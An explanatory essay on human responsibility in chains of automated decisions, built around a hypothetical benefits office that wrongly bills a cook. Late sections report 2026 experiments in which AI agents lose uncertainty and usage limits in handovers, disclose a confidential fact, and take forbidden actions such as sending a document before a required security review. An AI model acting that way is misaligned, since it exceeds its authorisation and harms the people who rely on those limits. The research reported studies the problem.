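# Keeping people responsible for decisions when one program's output feeds another

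## What the principle says

An organisation making a decision about a person, such as whether to grant a loan or reclaim a benefit, may run several computer programs in sequence. One program produces a score, a flag or a plan, and the next program acts on it. Such a sequence is a *decision chain*. The *upstream* program produces a result, the *downstream* program acts on it, and a *link* is any point where a result passes from one program to another, or to a person. Some programs use machine learning and others apply fixed rules. In an interview with Barbara Steffen, *Let's Talk AI with Holger Hermanns* (2025), the computer scientist Holger Hermanns describes his personal mission as helping to prevent "the disenfranchisement of the individuals through cascades of software-based automated decisions".

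One principle is that a program should not make a consequential decision based on another program's result unless competent people can intervene. Its supporters argue that only people can answer for a decision, and that people can judge what a result means in the situation at hand. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) gives both reasons, describing humans as capable of moral responsibility and able to respond to situations that rules cannot fully describe.

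The principle falls between a looser demand and a stricter one. *When Should Machines Make Decisions?* (Conn, 2017) presents the looser demand, that people choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems". An agency would arguably meet this demand if it chose once, when it bought the software, to delegate everything. The Vienna Manifesto on Digital Humanism makes the stricter demand, that people make the decisions themselves when those decisions affect human rights.

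### Decision, competence, intervention

A program's output is often less than a decision. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, distinguish prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. A program may predict that a borrower will default and recommend refusing the loan; the decision settles what happens to the borrower, and execution carries it out. The principle concerns decisions with serious effects. Article 22(1) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, supplies a usable threshold, which *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) quotes in full: the decision has legal effects for a person or affects that person in a similarly significant way. A map program's choice of route falls below this threshold. It is harder to determine which step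 in a chain the law treats as the decision. In the SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be a decision.

A program "takes" a decision, whether or not it has a mind, if its output takes effect unless somebody stops it. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call this the default path, the one a process follows when nobody outside it intervenes.

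A process diagram usually shows whether a person has to act before an output takes effect, but not whether that person thinks about the case. In 2017 the police in Durham, in the north of England, began using a program called HART that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the program, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's privacy watchdog for its own institutions. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a program's output without enough checking. *Rubber-stamping* is formal approval by someone who does not examine the decision. Where an operator accepts an output mainly because a program produced it, the EDPS considers the process equivalent to an automated one, even if a person signed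 the decision. It advises organisations to presume that a process is automated wherever operators rely heavily on recommendations.

A *competent intervention* is a change or halt made by someone with the knowledge, information, time and authority to make it. Scholars of oversight list more conditions, but these four are enough to show that competence depends on a person's position as well as their qualifications. In 2020, England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied, so its members could not intervene competently, whatever they knew.

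Having a place in the process also doesn't guarantee that a person can intervene. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* lists several reasons. People may understand the system or its effects poorly, or be unable to monitor every relevant step. Automation bias may keep them from acting. Some processes, such as high-frequency trades, run too fast for any human to intervene.

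### One case in a benefits office

When only one tool is involved, the person who decides can examine its output. *Forget the killing machine*, an article from HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, describes a bank whose statistical model estimates how likely an applicant is to repay a loan. A credit officer examines the estimate as a basis for the decision, and may notice that a young self-employed applicant has a sound business and merely lacks a long credit history.

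A chain of programs can remove that moment. For example, an imaginary benefits office uses three programs. Program A compares the income that claimants declare with their tax records. Program B classifies each mismatch, labeling some as "overpayment". Program C sends a demand for repayment.

A school cook who earns €900 a month claims a benefit from this office. She declares €900 for February and €900 for March, which is correct because the office counts pay in the month a person earns it. Her employer pays February's wages late, so the tax record shows nothing for February and €1,800 for March.

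1. Program A compares the figures month by month and passes on only the months in which the tax figure is higher. It reports a mismatch of €900 for March. Because the employer has misspelt her surname, it attaches a probability of 90% that the two records belong to the same person.
2. Program B puts the probability that a mismatch of this kind is an overpayment at 60%, assuming that the records do match. Its cutoff is 50%. The benefit falls by 50 cents for each extra euro of income, so the program writes "overpayment, €450".
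3. Program C reads the label and the amount and sends a letter demanding €450 within 28 days. After that it starts deducting the money from her benefit.

Anyone who compared the February figures with the March ones would have seen that she owes nothing, but program A filtered out the February figures and nobody looked at its result.

The letter also states the debt without any uncertainty. If a wrong match means that there is no debt, the chance that she owes the money is only 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, based on the programs' own figures. Program B turned the 60% into a label, and program C had no field for a probability.

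The result's meaning also changed between the two programs. A result's meaning depends on its *communicative context*: who produced it, for whom, for what purpose and when. The team that built program A intended a mismatch to prompt a clerk to look at two records, but the makers of program B used it as evidence of a debt.

Each group of staff, meanwhile, can honestly regard the decision as someone else's. The data team compares records, the supplier of program B sorts mismatches the data team has sent, and the correspondence unit posts letters about overpayments that, as far as it knows, somebody has established. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* says that when tasks are spread over people and technology, more complex systems make it harder to say afterwards who was responsible. It cites Matthias, who argues that a *responsibility gap* grows as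 people lose direct control over what computers do. A responsibility gap is a harm for which no person meets the usual conditions for being held responsible. The cook's letter is a debatable example, since somebody chose the 50% cutoff and somebody decided that program A should drop February.

A single tool is harder to tell apart from a chain than the bank example suggests. As the EDPS points out, the recommendation on an operator's screen often depends on a series of intermediate steps the system has already completed. A credit officer who sees one number may be relying on a chain without knowing it.

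### Where a person could stand

A *checkpoint* is a link where a person can examine, change or stop what passes through. The benefits office could put one in either of two places before the letter goes out. It could also give people a role after the letter goes out, or before the programs run.

| Position | What the person can look at | What the person can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Between A and B | The mismatch, and the February figures if the office keeps them | Whether the mismatch goes any further |
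| Between B and C | The label, the amount and any reasons attached | Whether the demand goes out |
| After C | The letter and the claimant's objection | The debt, once the claimant has already had the demand |
| Before the programs run | Rules, cutoffs and past errors | How the programs treat future cases |

Suppose the office puts the checkpoint between B and C. Program C can hold each demand until a caseworker approves it, or it can list the day's demands at noon and send them at five o'clock, except for any that the caseworker removes. A caseworker who must approve each decision is *in the loop*, and one who watches and may step in is *on the loop*. The difference is easiest to see when the caseworker is off sick, because no demands go out under the first arrangement and all of them go out under the second.

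Baum and Laux distinguish a person in the loop from a person on the loop by their causal role. The person in the loop is a gate, because the process can produce no effective output without their contribution, while the person on the loop is a switch, who can redirect a process that runs without them. They argue that the person's role changes in kind between level 5 of an influential scale of automation, where the person must approve an action, and level 6, where the person has a limited time to veto it, although the scale presents the two as differing only in degree.

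Requiring a person to approve every decision often protects people no better than having someone monitor decisions and step in when needed. A caseworker with 400 demands to approve before lunch will approve them with little scrutiny, while a colleague with the time and training to pull out the ten odd ones may do more good. Baum and Laux also conclude that a perfunctory approval step provides no meaningful oversight and that a well-prepared person on the loop may protect people better. Their argument is about structure, and experiments are needed to find out how often people in either position catch errors.

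Timing matters more to someone on the loop, because the process continues unless they intervene. A supervisor who audits last week's letters every Monday can correct the programs for the future but is too late to help the cook. If the office held the letters until after the audit, the same review would reach her case in time. Baum and Laux's test is whether a person can intervene before the output takes effect, however long that leaves. They also describe a third arrangement, in which people set limits in advance and revise them as they learn how the system behaves. Their example is a car's emergency brake. It acts too fast for anyone to correct, but a person can adjust its sensitivity beforehand. In the benefits office, a rule that program C may send no demand when the match between records is less than 95% certain would have stopped the cook's letter.

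Either position can satisfy the principle, provided that the person in it can intervene competently. But in a chain, the position has to be stated for a particular link, because the link determines what the person can find out. Saying only that the chain "has a human in the loop" leaves this out. The caseworker who approves letters is in the loop for the letter but has no part in program A's choice of which months to report. Social networks have the same arrangement on a large scale, with moderators reviewing posts that a program has already flagged as suspect. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* explains that earlier machine decisions limit what these moderators control. Posts that the program never flags do not reach them.

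### Four views of the principle

People who accept everything so far still disagree about what to do with the benefits office.

- **People must decide.** Nardelli, in *Strolling through Informatics 18: Cognitive Machines* (2025), would confine programs to the work of powerful assistants and leave every final decision with significant consequences for other people to a human being, so that an officer would have to decide that the cook owes the money before any letter went out.
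- **Oversight must be designed across the chain.** A caseworker at the last link can do little with a bare label, on this view, and the office has to plan what each program passes on, who can examine it and who may stop it, from program A onwards.
- **Human checks give false assurance.** Critics take the warning, which the EDPS also gives, that adding a person does not in itself ensure better outcomes, and conclude that a caseworker's signature may chiefly serve to make a bad chain look safe.
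- **Programs may check programs, within limits people set.** As people become unable to monitor or intervene in real time, autonomous systems are starting to monitor and control other autonomous systems, a shift that Dodig-Crnkovic describes in *Responsibility, Habit, and Control*, and defenders of this arrangement would let a fourth program hold back the cook's letter under rules that the office's staff wrote and can change.

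## The case for leaving consequential decisions to people

The view that people must make consequential decisions goes back at least to the 1970s. One of its best-known early advocates was Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who had worked on a system that processed cheques for the Bank of America. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning what users typed back into questions. He was startled by how quickly people became emotionally involved with it. According to *The Limits of Computation*, he accepted in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason* that computers could make judicial decisions, but argued that people ought not to give them such tasks. Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025) quotes his view that some acts of thought "ought to be attempted only by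 humans".

Weizenbaum wrote as a dissenter, but by 2019 the view had a movement behind it. The Digital Humanism Initiative's *Vienna Manifesto on Digital Humanism* (2019) had 31 academic authors, and more than a thousand experts and organisations later signed it, according to Prem's *Principles of digital humanism* (2024). The signatories want the people who make decisions affecting human rights to answer for them, and say automated systems "should only support human decision making, not replace it". A plain-language edition, CAIML's *Vienna Manifesto on Digital Humanism*, gives policing, welfare, hiring and healthcare as examples, so it covers the benefits office. Its wording is slightly milder, asking organisations not to leave such decisions "entirely to machines". A clerk approving 400 letters in a morning might meet that standard, although this edition also limits automated systems to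 a supporting role.

Supporters of this view tend to mix three arguments: that nobody can hold a program to account, that some decisions need judgment that rules and models cannot supply, and that an authority owes people a decision by someone who can hear them. Each argument rules out something different in the benefits office, and advances in AI have weakened some of them more than others.

### Who can answer for the letter

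A typed page, apparently from an internal IBM training course in 1979, contains the most famous version of the accountability argument. It says that "a computer can never be held accountable" and that a computer must therefore never make a management decision. Because the page's origin is uncertain, it is better evidence of how people argue today than of what IBM believed in 1979. According to *A computer can never be held accountable* (Willison, 2025), someone found the page among their father's work papers, and a picture of it probably first appeared online in February 2017. A flood destroyed the original in 2019, and IBM's archivist searched several times without finding a copy. Bonderud's *AI decision-making*, on IBM's website, still quotes the line and attributes it to a 1979 training manual.

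If nobody can hold a program to account, somebody else must answer for what it does, but that alone doesn't require that person to make each decision. The philosopher Trystan Goetze, in the APA Blog's *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, compares the people who build and run a system to parents, who are expected to put things right after a child misbehaves even though they did not control what the child did. Developers and operators should likewise explain the system's decisions, apologise for its mistakes and fix them. The director of the benefits office could accept that duty for every letter program C sends, and the accountability argument would then give no reason to put a caseworker at each link.

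Such a promise may be empty, because a person can answer for a decision only if they can find out how it was made. *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (Weizenbaum, 1972) described huge military and government systems that teams had patched together over many years. By the time these systems came into use, most of their programmers had left and no single person understood them. Decisions then followed rules that nobody knew explicitly and nobody dared to change for fear of breaking the system. Weizenbaum contrasted these systems with Mathlab, an early mathematics program built on explicit theory. Program errors aside, anyone who thought a Mathlab result was wrong could dispute the theory behind it, while users of the patchwork systems had nothing to dispute. Even when Weizenbaum's father settled arguments by saying "it is written", Weizenbaum could read the text, imagine its author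 and disagree.

In the benefits office, this argument rules out any letter that nobody can give reasons for. It allows the office to keep using all three programs if the director knows that program A drops the months in which the tax figure is lower and has the power to change that. If she doesn't know, her signature on the policy is of little use to the cook.

The argument also holds however capable the programs become. As Goetze points out, even the most accurate system may make errors, and a technically correct output can still do harm, so someone has to answer for the result. A program that understood benefits law perfectly would still have no job to lose and no money to compensate anyone. Whether anyone can fairly take the blame is a separate question, known as the problem of responsibility gaps.

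### Judgment and calculation

Weizenbaum borrowed the contrast between judging and calculating from the political philosopher Hannah Arendt, who had written that policymakers "did not judge; they calculated". He made a related distinction between deciding and choosing. Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a short guide to his book, explains that deciding is a computational activity that can eventually be programmed, while choosing depends on judgment, which includes non-mathematical factors such as emotions.

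Jacob Palme, a Swedish researcher on computer-mediated communication, gives a more everyday version of the argument. In *Can Computers Decide what is Right and Wrong?* (1997), he warned against building too much rule-checking into software, because people apply rules with discretion and computers are not so good at it. His example is a breath analyser that stops a car from starting if the driver has been drinking. A man has a heart attack, and the only person who can drive him to hospital is his wife, who has drunk a little. In a later version of the essay, *Can Computers Decide what is Legal and Illegal?*, Palme distinguishes two ways to install the device. A "stopper" keeps the car from starting, while a "reporter" lets her drive and records the violation, and a human judge decides afterwards whether the emergency excused her.

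*Against the Mind of a Mindless Age, the Power of Computers*, a paper by Klaus Fuchs-Kittowski for a conference in March 2025, applies the same thought to war. Fuchs-Kittowski, a former professor of information processing at Humboldt University in Berlin, argues that people must assess complex situations comprehensively and not merely calculate them. Military models leave out the soldiers' will to fight and the suffering of the population, and he thinks anyone who considered these would very probably conclude that the two sides should negotiate. He would happily hand over routine mental work that people can reduce to formal steps. Enrico Nardelli, who co-wrote the manifesto, objects to what programs leave out, because software represents only an abstraction of a real phenomenon. *Strolling through informatics #23* (Nardelli, 2025) compares treating the abstraction as the real thing to confusing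 a map with the territory.

By this reasoning, program A may go on comparing figures because that is routine work. The problem starts when program B turns a mismatch into a debt and program C acts on it. The cook's case illustrates this poorly, because better arithmetic would have cleared her. Her neighbour's case is a better test. Suppose the neighbour really did receive €450 too much, because she reported a new job three weeks late while her father was dying. Under the rule she owes the money, but the rule doesn't settle whether the office should reclaim it now, wait or let it go. Under the judgment argument, a person must consider that question before the office sends a demand.

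Palme wrote that computers cannot recognise when a special case calls for an exception. That was a fair description of the software of 1997 and still fits a fixed cutoff like program B's, but current language models can read the neighbour's letter, pick out her father's illness as a reason for leniency and draft a reasoned decision to waive the debt. The manifesto's signatories conceded in 2019 that machines surpass people at many tasks, even analytic deduction. Anyone who rests the case on what programs cannot do has to keep revising it as programs improve. Critics such as Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, have long wanted evidence about performance to play a large part in settling which decisions computers should make.

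The 2025 versions have their own problems. Fuchs-Kittowski argues that a computer cannot judge whether its own behaviour is right or wrong because it has no consciousness. Even if he is correct, its decisions about benefits may be no worse than a caseworker's. Nardelli's point about the map also applies to the caseworker, who usually knows the neighbour only from a file.

Advances in AI less easily weaken Weizenbaum's own position, because he never relied on a limit to machine intelligence. The AI pioneer John McCarthy had read his book as claiming that computers cannot reason as powerfully as people. Weizenbaum (1976) denied making that claim in *A Response to John McCarthy*. He saw no way to set a limit on the intelligence a computer might attain, and thought it wrong to argue from present ignorance that something is impossible. He objected that a computer learns about the world differently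 from a human being, so its intelligence must remain alien to some human affairs. He wrote in the book that a computer might reach correct decisions, but always on grounds "no human being should be willing to accept".

Current models learn from a vast amount of human writing, including writing about grief and debt, and they often produce reasons that a thoughtful caseworker would accept. They have still never sat beside a dying parent. If a model's decision and stated reasons match those of a good caseworker, someone who still objects to the model deciding is relying on a moral conviction about who should make such choices. That conviction is respectable, but test results cannot confirm or refute it.

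### Someone who can hear the claimant

Goetze describes a student who applies for a loan in person. The bank's adviser overlooks an offer for students with no credit history, but the applicant can speak up and prove that she is a student. If an online system never asks whether she is a student, she has no way to tell it. If an adviser refuses her the loan, she can ask for reasons, challenge them, and go to a supervisor or a regulator. With an automated system, she may not know whom to approach.

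This argument fits the cook's case much better than the argument from judgment does. She needed only to explain that February's wages came late, but no program had a field for that. Under this argument, program C could not demand money, or at least could not deduct it, until a person with the power to drop the debt had asked for her side. Palme's "reporter" arrangement comes close to this, because the program records the mismatch, her benefit continues, and an official hears from her before deciding whether to take it further.

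But part of the argument depends on what machines can do. A system that handles ordinary language can take in facts its designers never listed. An office could let such a system ask the cook about February, check her answer against the payroll and cancel the debt at eleven at night, when the office's telephone line is closed. If being heard means somebody or something takes her facts into account, she may be better off with the program than with an official who has four minutes for her.

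The remaining argument concerns respect, and Weizenbaum made it most directly about psychotherapy. McCarthy saw no objection to therapy by computer if it cured people. Weizenbaum replied that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and that he feared a machine's patients would see themselves as mere objects. He believed that treating someone as less than a whole person dehumanises them. This was his belief about the effects on patients and on human culture, and he had no data to support it. Some claimants may feel humiliated by a program, while others may prefer one to a contemptuous clerk. The argument therefore makes a strong case for letting every claimant reach a person who can change the result, but a weaker one for having a person decide every claim from the start.

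### Clerks who follow rules and programmers who write them

Many officials also apply rules mechanically, which is an obvious objection to leaving decisions to them. Weizenbaum would have agreed that they do, since the calculating policymakers Arendt described were people. Fuchs-Kittowski answers that people can behave like automata but don't have to. Palme replies more practically that ordinary offices depend on small departures from the rules. Workers who want to put pressure on an employer without going on strike sometimes follow every rule to the letter, which brings work to a halt.

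That reply only helps if the office allows departures. *Ought Computers Adjudicate?* first asks why judges should adjudicate, because the answer would show what a computer replacing them would have to provide. The same question works for caseworkers. They add nothing to program B if the office wants them only to confirm that 60% is more than 50%. If it wants them to notice late wages and dying fathers, it has to give them the time and authority to act on what they notice. Discretion has its own risks, since an official can use it to favour some claimants and punish others. But programs do not remove that danger, because, as Goetze notes, they often learn from records of biased human decisions. It is fair to compare the program with the overworked official the cook would actually meet, and the program will sometimes be better.

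Another objection is that people have already decided, because somebody wrote the rules. Much of the evidence for this comes from supporters of human decisions. Palme calls the people who design programs rule-makers, and Nardelli stresses that human choices determine what a system represents and how it processes what it represents. If the objection is right, the person who set program B's cutoff decided the cook's case months in advance, and the demand that humans decide is trivially met.

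But whoever set the cutoff decided about a category of mismatches and knew nothing about the cook. A written rule has the same defect, but a clerk who reads it can make an exception, which a program enforcing it does not allow. The objection is even weaker when one program's output feeds another. Nobody in the benefits office decided that wages paid late create a debt. That rule resulted from combining one team's filter with another team's cutoff, and it has no author the cook could ask to reconsider. Weizenbaum complained of this condition in 1972.

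The objection does have force where the rule-makers are known but remote. *The computer*, a chapter of the book *Limits to Pain*, considers who might set the norms that a sentencing computer applies, from the United Nations, through the county and the municipality, to the victim and the offender. The closer the norm-setters are to the people concerned, the less necessary the computer becomes, and it is superfluous when the victim and the offender set the norms, because they can talk to each other. A benefits agency with a million claimants cannot work that way, so most of its decisions will follow rules made at a distance, whether a clerk or a program applies them. Supporters of human decisions can still ask the agency to let a claimant speak to someone with the authority to set the rule aside.

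### From a manifesto to government policy

Governments began to take up digital humanism soon after the manifesto appeared. According to Prem, Austria's 2020 coalition agreement listed it as a topic, and in June 2021 the foreign ministers of Austria, the Czech Republic and Slovakia signed a declaration on it. The broader idea that people must stay in charge is now British policy. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of MPs that nations must agree on the core principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants its members to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI that November. The United States may not follow. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) contrasts Burnham's position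 with that of President Trump, who wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

Burnham was talking about advanced AI that might soon improve itself without human direction, which is a very different case from letters about overpaid benefits. He also proposed a weaker standard than the manifesto's. The first of his four proposed guardrails is that AI does what people want, and that they can tell when it is going wrong "and step in". A benefits office with a trained supervisor on the loop could meet that standard without meeting the manifesto's.

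## Why a program's result needs interpreting, and what is lost between programs

A person can step in only after noticing that something is wrong, and the pay figures in the school cook's case were all accurate. The mistake lay in what the benefits office took the March figure to mean, and it came about in three steps:

1. The tax record holds a value, 1,800, beside a name and a month.
2. The people who designed the record gave the value a meaning: this employer paid this worker €1,800 during March.
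3. The benefits office wants to know what she was entitled to, and reads the same value as €1,800 earned in March.

The figure is true as the designers read it but false as the benefits office reads it. A tax official could honestly have said it was correct, and a benefits lawyer could honestly have said it wasn't. A result's meaning depends on how people produced it and what the reader wants it for. Once the reader says whether the question is about pay earned or pay received, the figure is either right or wrong.

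### Context and purpose

Weizenbaum's *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (1967) made this argument about conversation. In one exchange ELIZA, his imitation psychotherapist, treats "maybe" as a no after one question and as a yes after another. The word "tone" probably refers to muscles when an internist uses it and to sound when an ear specialist does. Weizenbaum concluded that understanding requires an established context, and added that people understand each other only well enough for some purpose. The tax record is good enough for working out a year's tax, where it rarely matters whether February's wages arrived in March, but it is too crude for a benefit that the office calculates monthly.

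He also thought a program should reveal its misunderstandings. The first ELIZA hid them to keep the conversation going. A later version could calculate, and it had rules for the areas of circles and spheres. When a user asked for the area of a ball with a radius of 10, it asked whether a ball was a circle, and the user said no. It then asked whether a ball was a sphere, and when the user said yes, it gave an area of about 1,257. If the user had said yes to the circle, it would have given about 314. The benefits office's chain resembles the first ELIZA because program B always produces a label and cannot ask whether "March" refers to earning or to payment.

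*Like Circles in the Water*, by Sileno, Boer and colleagues, extends the argument from words to decisions. It argues that an algorithmic decision gets its meaning from what people do before and after it, not from the program or its data. An insurer that uses ethnicity to set premiums discriminates, while an online shop that uses it to suggest the colour of a dress may not. If patients agree to share their data for health research, a company that uses the same data for marketing breaks that agreement. Most technical remedies for unfairness adjust the data or the model, but Sileno and colleagues want to control where results go and how they are used.

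This argument is slightly overstated, since program A's filter is part of the program itself, and it harmed the cook. But the argument does explain why program A's makers could test it thoroughly and still not know whether its results were safe to use, because that depended on program B, which another team built.

### What the makers know

The makers of a program can write down what its results mean, but they may not know everything they have decided. Floyd (1992), in *Human Questions in Computer Science*, describes how software developers learn to treat an organisation as a given that they must copy faithfully into a model. She argues that they are choosing which aspects matter, and that they make only a small part of these choices explicitly. Program A's team may never have discussed what counts as a month's pay, in which case the documentation won't mention it.

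The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur thought that even thorough documents miss something. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), he argued that programmers build up a "theory" of how their program handles some part of the world. Someone with this theory can explain what each part of the program corresponds to, justify it, and see how to adapt it to a new demand.

One of his two cases concerns a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into instructions for a machine. One group had written it and a second group wanted to extend it. The second group was highly motivated and had the full program text and extensive design notes. In several major cases it still proposed patches that would have destroyed the compiler's power and simplicity, and it overlooked facilities that the documentation discussed at length. The first group spotted these problems instantly. Other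 programmers later took over the extended compiler without the first group's help, and after about ten years their additions had made its original structure ineffective.

Naur called a program dead once the team that holds its theory has broken up. A dead program may still produce useful results, and people notice that it is dead only when someone asks for a change that nobody can make intelligently. In a decision chain, they may take even longer to notice, because the makers of program B can use program A's output for a new purpose without changing program A, so they never have to find out whether anyone still understands it.

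Naur also considered it "strictly impossible" to rebuild a program's theory from its documentation alone. Two cases can't support a claim that strong, but they show that even good documentation can be insufficient for careful readers.

Rosenberg (1980), in *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, a thesis that Weizenbaum supervised, points out that a system's incomprehensibility, unlike an orange's colour, depends on who is trying to understand it. An airline's booking system may be clear to the clerks who use it every day but very complex to the analysts who have to modify it. Rosenberg adds that most users lack the time and money to verify the output they depend on.

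### One flag in two offices

Suppose that a program flags benefit claims as possible fraud. It catches 90% of fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. One office runs it only on claims that its clerks already find suspicious, of which 10% are fraudulent. A second office runs it on every claim it receives, of which 1% are fraudulent. If the program's error rates are the same in both places, 10,000 claims in each office give these results:

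| | First office (10% fraud) | Second office (1% fraud) |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 1,000 | 100 |
| Fraudulent claims flagged | 900 | 90 |
| Honest claims | 9,000 | 9,900 |
| Honest claims flagged | 450 | 495 |
| Share of flags that are right | 900 of 1,350, about 67% | 90 of 585, about 15% |

The flag provides equally strong evidence in both offices. It is 18 times as likely to appear on a fraudulent claim as on an honest one (90% divided by 5%), so it multiplies the odds of fraud by 18. The odds rise from 1:9 to 2:1 in the first office, but only from 1:99 to 2:11 in the second. A flag is more likely to be right than wrong only if more than about 5.3% of the claims are fraudulent.

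Attaching a probability to each flag would not solve this. If the makers tuned the program for the first office and had it print "67% likely to be fraud", the number would be badly wrong in the second. The correct probability depends on how common fraud is among the second office's claims, which the makers could not have known when they built the program. So part of the context needed to interpret a result has to come from whoever receives it, because the upstream program doesn't have it.

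How the flags are used matters as much as the percentage that are correct. A clerk in the second office who telephones all 585 flagged people will reach 90 of the 100 fraudsters, which may be a good use of a few weeks. A downstream program that suspends payments at every flag will cut off 495 honest people. It receives the same word, "fraud", in both offices and treats every flag alike. Someone who knows the setting can discount a signal, as missile-warning officers have done when an alarm did not fit what else they knew. The drop from 1,350 flags to 585 is a clue only to someone who looks at the totals, which a program that handles one claim at a time does not have.

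### What a link fixes and what it drops

A threshold such as program B's gives the same label to a mismatch at 51% and one at 99%. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out tasks in several steps. "Confidence laundering" is the paper's term for what happens when an uncertain decision takes the form of a complete and valid instruction, which the next component then trusts too much. In the paper's experiments, every model was less overconfident when the result came with a signal of the earlier uncertainty.

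They consider a single confidence score inadequate because it doesn't indicate why a result is doubtful. In the cook's case, "60%" would have been less useful than "her wages may have been late". They propose passing on part of the first model's internal state, which might help the next program, but a caseworker could not easily read it.

A data field determines in advance how its contents will be interpreted. Program C has a field for the amount owed, so it treats any number that arrives there as a debt. Organisations have good reasons to use such fields. Winograd (1993) argued in *Categories, disciplines, and social coordination* that large, dispersed organisations need shared structure because their members can't clear up every vague message through personal contact. But a caveat is lost if it has no field of its own.

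When a message is used for a new purpose, the message itself stays the same, so people have no reason to notice the change. In their 1986 book *Understanding Computers and Cognition*, Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores discuss *breakdowns*, the moments when something stops working and people see the assumptions they had been relying on. A clerk who hears a colleague say "she was overpaid" may ask "according to whom?", and a small breakdown like this would have saved the cook. In the chain of programs, the number fits the field and the software runs without an error, so nothing prompts that question. Winograd and Flores did not oppose computers in offices. The 2017 blog post *Winograd and Flores wrote this in 1984. Have things changed much?* quotes their hope that new communication technology would help people anticipate breakdowns, and describes their view of computers as tools for tracking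 the commitments people make to each other.

Commitment is also lost between programs. The colleague who says that the cook was overpaid has committed herself to giving grounds if anyone asks. *Creativity And Commitment* quotes the book's claim that a computer "can never enter into a commitment", although it can convey those of its designers. Program A's designers had vouched for a mismatch, not for the debt in the cook's letter.

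### Handovers between AI agents

Language models weaken much of this argument because they can use context and they exchange text, which has room for caveats. John McCarthy expected a technical answer to such problems. In *Winograd's vagueness* (1986), he conceded that some of Winograd and Flores's examples were difficult for existing methods, and suggested that programs might need formal descriptions of contexts. Language models have largely justified his optimism, although they learned to handle context from text instead. A current model given the cook's figures for both months could include a note for the next program that her wages had probably come late.

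Several experiments from 2026 tested how much of such a message gets through. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, built 56 small text games with hidden rules. The study compared a single agent that played eight times and kept its whole history with a chain of eight agents that each played once and left the next player a note of at most 300 characters. All six models learned less in the chain, losing between 19% and 48% of what the single agent gained from experience.

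On the games with the largest losses, most of the loss for the two strongest models came from summarising summaries. When Liu kept the short notes but let each writer consult the complete record, these models recovered 70% and 82% of the loss. New agents that received the complete record of earlier games also did about as well as the agent that had played them. The length limit was not the main cause, since the games' designer could state all the rules within 300 characters.

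Newcomers rebuilt the necessary knowledge from a written record, which is evidence against Naur's claim that this is "strictly impossible", although the games were tiny and the record was complete. But as Liu observes, a note holds only what its writer has worked out. An agent can't pass on a detail whose importance nobody has yet recognised, such as February's missing wages. With better models, the loss still occurred, but in harder games.

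Passing on everything may also lead to mistakes, since an agent can make more of them as its input gets longer. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) separates this effect from the effect of starting with a summary. Its "handoff tax" is the extra failure that comes from starting with a summary, after allowing for the burden of reading the full text.

Short summaries can also keep facts but drop the limits on their use. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Without Rules*, had models summarise conversations that contained both facts for the next agent and limits on how to use them, such as "for the scheduler only". Summaries capped at 25 words lost between 25% and 39% of these limits, depending on the model, but none of the facts needed for the task. Longer summaries kept most of the limits, so the word cap caused much of the loss.

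The wording of the handover also mattered. GPT-5-mini disclosed a confidential fact from the handover in 35 of 48 trials when the accompanying advice was only to "use discretion", and in 2 of 48 when the handover called the fact confidential.

A requirement can also remain in the text but no longer be presented as binding. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document that nobody may share before a security review. The first agent notices that the approval is missing. In the handover, the approval is described as a formality to complete later, and the next agent acknowledges the gap but asks to send the document anyway. The first agent had identified the obstacle correctly in all 1,296 trials of the main experiment. After several rounds of summarising, 97.2% of the handovers no longer presented it as binding, and the next agent chose a forbidden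 action in 31.9% of cases.

Sun and colleagues also tried to repair 64 handovers, most of them damaged, by restoring four items: the instruction to stop, the missing condition, the authority who could supply it, and a safe alternative. Forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. Prompting the receiving agent to check for authorisation, without repairing the handovers, reduced them to 1.6%, but any later program would have had the same problem. These rates do not measure how common the failure is in real offices, because the tasks were artificial, the researchers designed many of the handovers to put pressure on the requirement, and the receiving agent was instructed not to treat caveats alone as an obstacle.

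An explanation may mislead even if it is passed on unchanged. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews studies in which language models preferred decisive wording to hedges and reported 94% confidence on average, regardless of how good their explanations were. The 94% figure comes from 2023, so current models may do better. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that the receiving agent may also add errors by inventing details that are missing from an ambiguous message.

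### Who settles a disputed meaning

Most of these losses are design faults, and the researchers fixed many of them. The benefits office could keep the full record, give every program access to it, and store caveats in their own fields. The cook's case would then be easy, because the office's rules already settle it.

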